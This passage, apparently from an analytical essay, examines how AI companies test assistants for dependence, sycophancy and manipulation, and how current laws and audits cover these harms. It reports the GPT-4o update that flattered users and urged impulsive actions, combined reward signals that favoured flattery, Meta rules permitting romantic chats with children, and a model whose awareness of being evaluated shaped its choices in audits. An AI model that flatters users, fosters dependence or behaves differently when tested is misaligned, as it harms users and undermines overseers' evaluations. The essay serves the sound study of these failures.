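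The manipulation test also concerns someone who uses the model to deceive the public. The fully trained model refused to run the campaigns at all. The test would not detect an assistant that steers its own user, such as one that keeps recommending a sponsor's lentils to Ana.

Anthropic does publish unfavourable results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Its mental health results were about the same.

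OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to covering the harms of personalisation. It tests six categories of risk for users under 18, including emotional reliance, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to role-play romance with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency.

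OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. It repeats these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The safeguard uses a form of memory to make the assistant more careful, but users have somewhat less privacy because the system has to keep a record of those signs.

OpenAI warns that its tests consist of hard cases and do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. The tests also measure what the model writes, not whether a teenager comes to depend on it.

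### Counting attached users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI also found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

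These shares are small, but they represent many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, reports that ChatGPT has 500 million users a week, so 0.15% is 750,000 people and 0.07% is 350,000. A trial of a new model on 10,000 users would include only about 15 people with signs of attachment and seven with signs of an emergency, too few to change an average rating.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced these estimates of attachment among ChatGPT users. They also depend on how OpenAI defines attachment and how well it can detect it. Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment, or how those users were doing six months later.

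OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. A language model grades the answers against OpenAI's policies. Windows Central reports that compliance on emotional reliance rose from 50% with the previous GPT-5 model to 97% with the updated one, and from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms.

The second improvement means that the share of bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Two other measures showed smaller reductions. OpenAI estimated that bad answers fell by 65% in recent real conversations about mental health, and human experts found 39% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. The three figures do not contradict each other, because they involve different conversations and the experts compared the update with an older model. But a company that published only the first figure would give a much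 more favourable impression.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such updates with several weighted reward signals. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

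To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer five points higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add three points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by two points with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by one with both. A team that tested each change separately would never see the flattering answer win, so it would find no reason to stop.

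The OpenAI case therefore counts against the reasoning of Chen and colleagues, who infer in their impact statement that a combination is safe because its parts are. It shows that a combination of apparently harmless improvements can go wrong in a real product. It does not prove that Chen and colleagues' method has the same fault, because OpenAI combined its changes during training and their method combines them during decoding.

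OpenAI's review had several stages:

- **Automated tests** of abilities and behaviour generally gave good results.
- **Safety tests** that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. None tracked sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model before release. Some said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
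- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The measurements were favourable, while testers felt vaguely uneasy. Managers released the GPT-4o update because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

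OpenAI's user trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to like sycophantic answers, so a sycophantic model should do well when users rate it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings both as a training signal and as one of the measures in its user trials, so the trial was likely to repeat the mistake made in training instead of exposing it.

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

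OpenAI also found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. This is consistent with the mixed results from independent tests, in which the effect depended on what the model remembered.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and describe the known limitations of each update. These changes address what went wrong. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes the limitations, but they cannot easily check whether testers' concerns ever block a release.

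In its first statement, OpenAI also said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people. Personalisation would help with that, but a similar fault could then be harder to notice, because it might affect only some users.

### Meta's internal rules

OpenAI misjudged its evidence, while Meta's written rules conflicted with its stated policy. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set standards for what the company's chatbots could say. Its examples of acceptable behaviour included romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

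Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Even if the examples were a mistake, they matter because the people who train and assess a chatbot need examples to apply a general policy. A chatbot that flirted with a child could have passed a check against Meta's internal standards while breaking the policy Meta described publicly. An auditor therefore has to read the detailed rules, as a journalist was the first to do in this case, and test whether the product follows them.

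### Why a company can miss its own risks

Both failures happened at companies with large staffs and formal reviews. Commercial pressure is one reason such reviews fail. Testing takes time, and a company that delays a release may lose users to a competitor. Personalised assistants add another conflict, because a warmer manner can make people want to return. A company that measures success by repeat use may count attachment as a good result.

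David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 after three and a half years at the company. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) describes an interview in which he said the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises an essay in which he argued that moving rapidly from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. Robinson wants AI companies to have overlapping safeguards like those of nuclear power plants and busy airports, and thinks new laws alone will not be enough.

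OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to an October 2026 article in Digital Market Reports. The News International gives this some support, reporting that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing, and had stopped training its most advanced models.

Robinson's main concern was autonomous AI agents, not assistants that flatter their users, but one of Robinson's criticisms closely fits the GPT-4o case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI had made a milder version of this point in 2025, when it wrote that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use.

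Learning from use works best when failures are quick and visible. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem in two days because the change was sudden and affected everyone. Dependence may take months to develop, and by then a company may have replaced the model several times. In the British trial of friendlier assistants, people's ratings and their attachment moved in different directions within only four weeks.

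Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a specific choice in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating whether this awareness makes the results look better or worse, or by how much.

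The distortion could be modest. Suppose an audit finds a fault in 1% of conversations, all of them among the 57% in which the model's awareness of being tested played no such role. The fault rate within that group would be about 1.8%, less than twice the published figure. The distortion could be much larger if the model mainly recognises tests in situations where it would otherwise misbehave.

Company assessments are still needed despite these weaknesses. Outside researchers can question an assistant through ordinary accounts, as Jarin and colleagues did, or build their own, as Velez and colleagues did. They cannot see how attachment changes across hundreds of millions of users, compare versions that the company never released or find out which reward signal caused a problem. Without OpenAI's account, nobody outside the company could have traced the GPT-4o failure to a combination of changes.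 But outsiders need to be able to check such accounts and obtain results that a company would prefer not to publish.

### Do outside checks cover these harms?

New laws and agreements provide some checks, but most are aimed at catastrophes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

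The New York law resembles California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Dependence does not fit this definition. If an assistant made 100,000 people slightly more isolated, or exposed their secrets one at a time, there would be no single incident. The GPT-4o update would almost certainly not have met the definition either, although it reached far more than 50 people.

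Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could discover that a company ignored its own testers or kept internal rules that contradicted its public ones. But if the audit covers only the company's framework for catastrophic risk, the auditor may not look at how the company handles attachment or memory.

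The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, could produce results sooner. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Until those standards appear, it is unclear whether the auditors will examine anything relevant to personalisation. The companies will also hire their own auditors, and specialised companion apps such as Replika are not part of the agreement.

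The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. It bans companies of any size from using manipulative techniques, and a related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. Both bans require actual or likely significant harm, which a regulator might find hard to prove when an assistant nudges each user only slightly.

The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The code of practice for these providers lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic's manipulation tiers are part of the framework it uses to comply with the code and with California's law. The code mainly covers large-scale influence, rather than cases such as an assistant making one lonely person dependent on it. Privacy falls mostly under the GDPR, which already applies to users' profiles.

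| Check | Does it cover dependence, privacy or manipulation? | Does it apply to someone combining open models at home? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only where they contribute to a catastrophe | No, because of the revenue threshold |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Probably only if the audited framework includes them | No, it covers large developers |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Unclear until the standards appear | No, it covers six companies |
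| EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Not to purely personal use |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Manipulation on a large scale | Very unlikely |

The laws on companion chatbots deal with dependence more directly than any of these, though they rely heavily on notices. Regulators could also extend the audits. An auditor who already has access to a company's release records could check whether the company tested the complete product, including memory and persona, and whether anyone followed users for more than a few days.

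None of this would apply to a hobbyist who combines open models at home. European Commission guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and combining models during decoding uses no training computation. A hobbyist who offered the result to other people could still break the ban on manipulation, but a regulator could act only after finding out about it.

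The companies that release the components are easier to oversee. Before publishing a safety-tuned model, a large developer could test what happens when someone gives it a negative weight, and auditors could ask for the result. But many preference models come from individuals and teams too small for the American rules to cover, and they may never publish a safety test.
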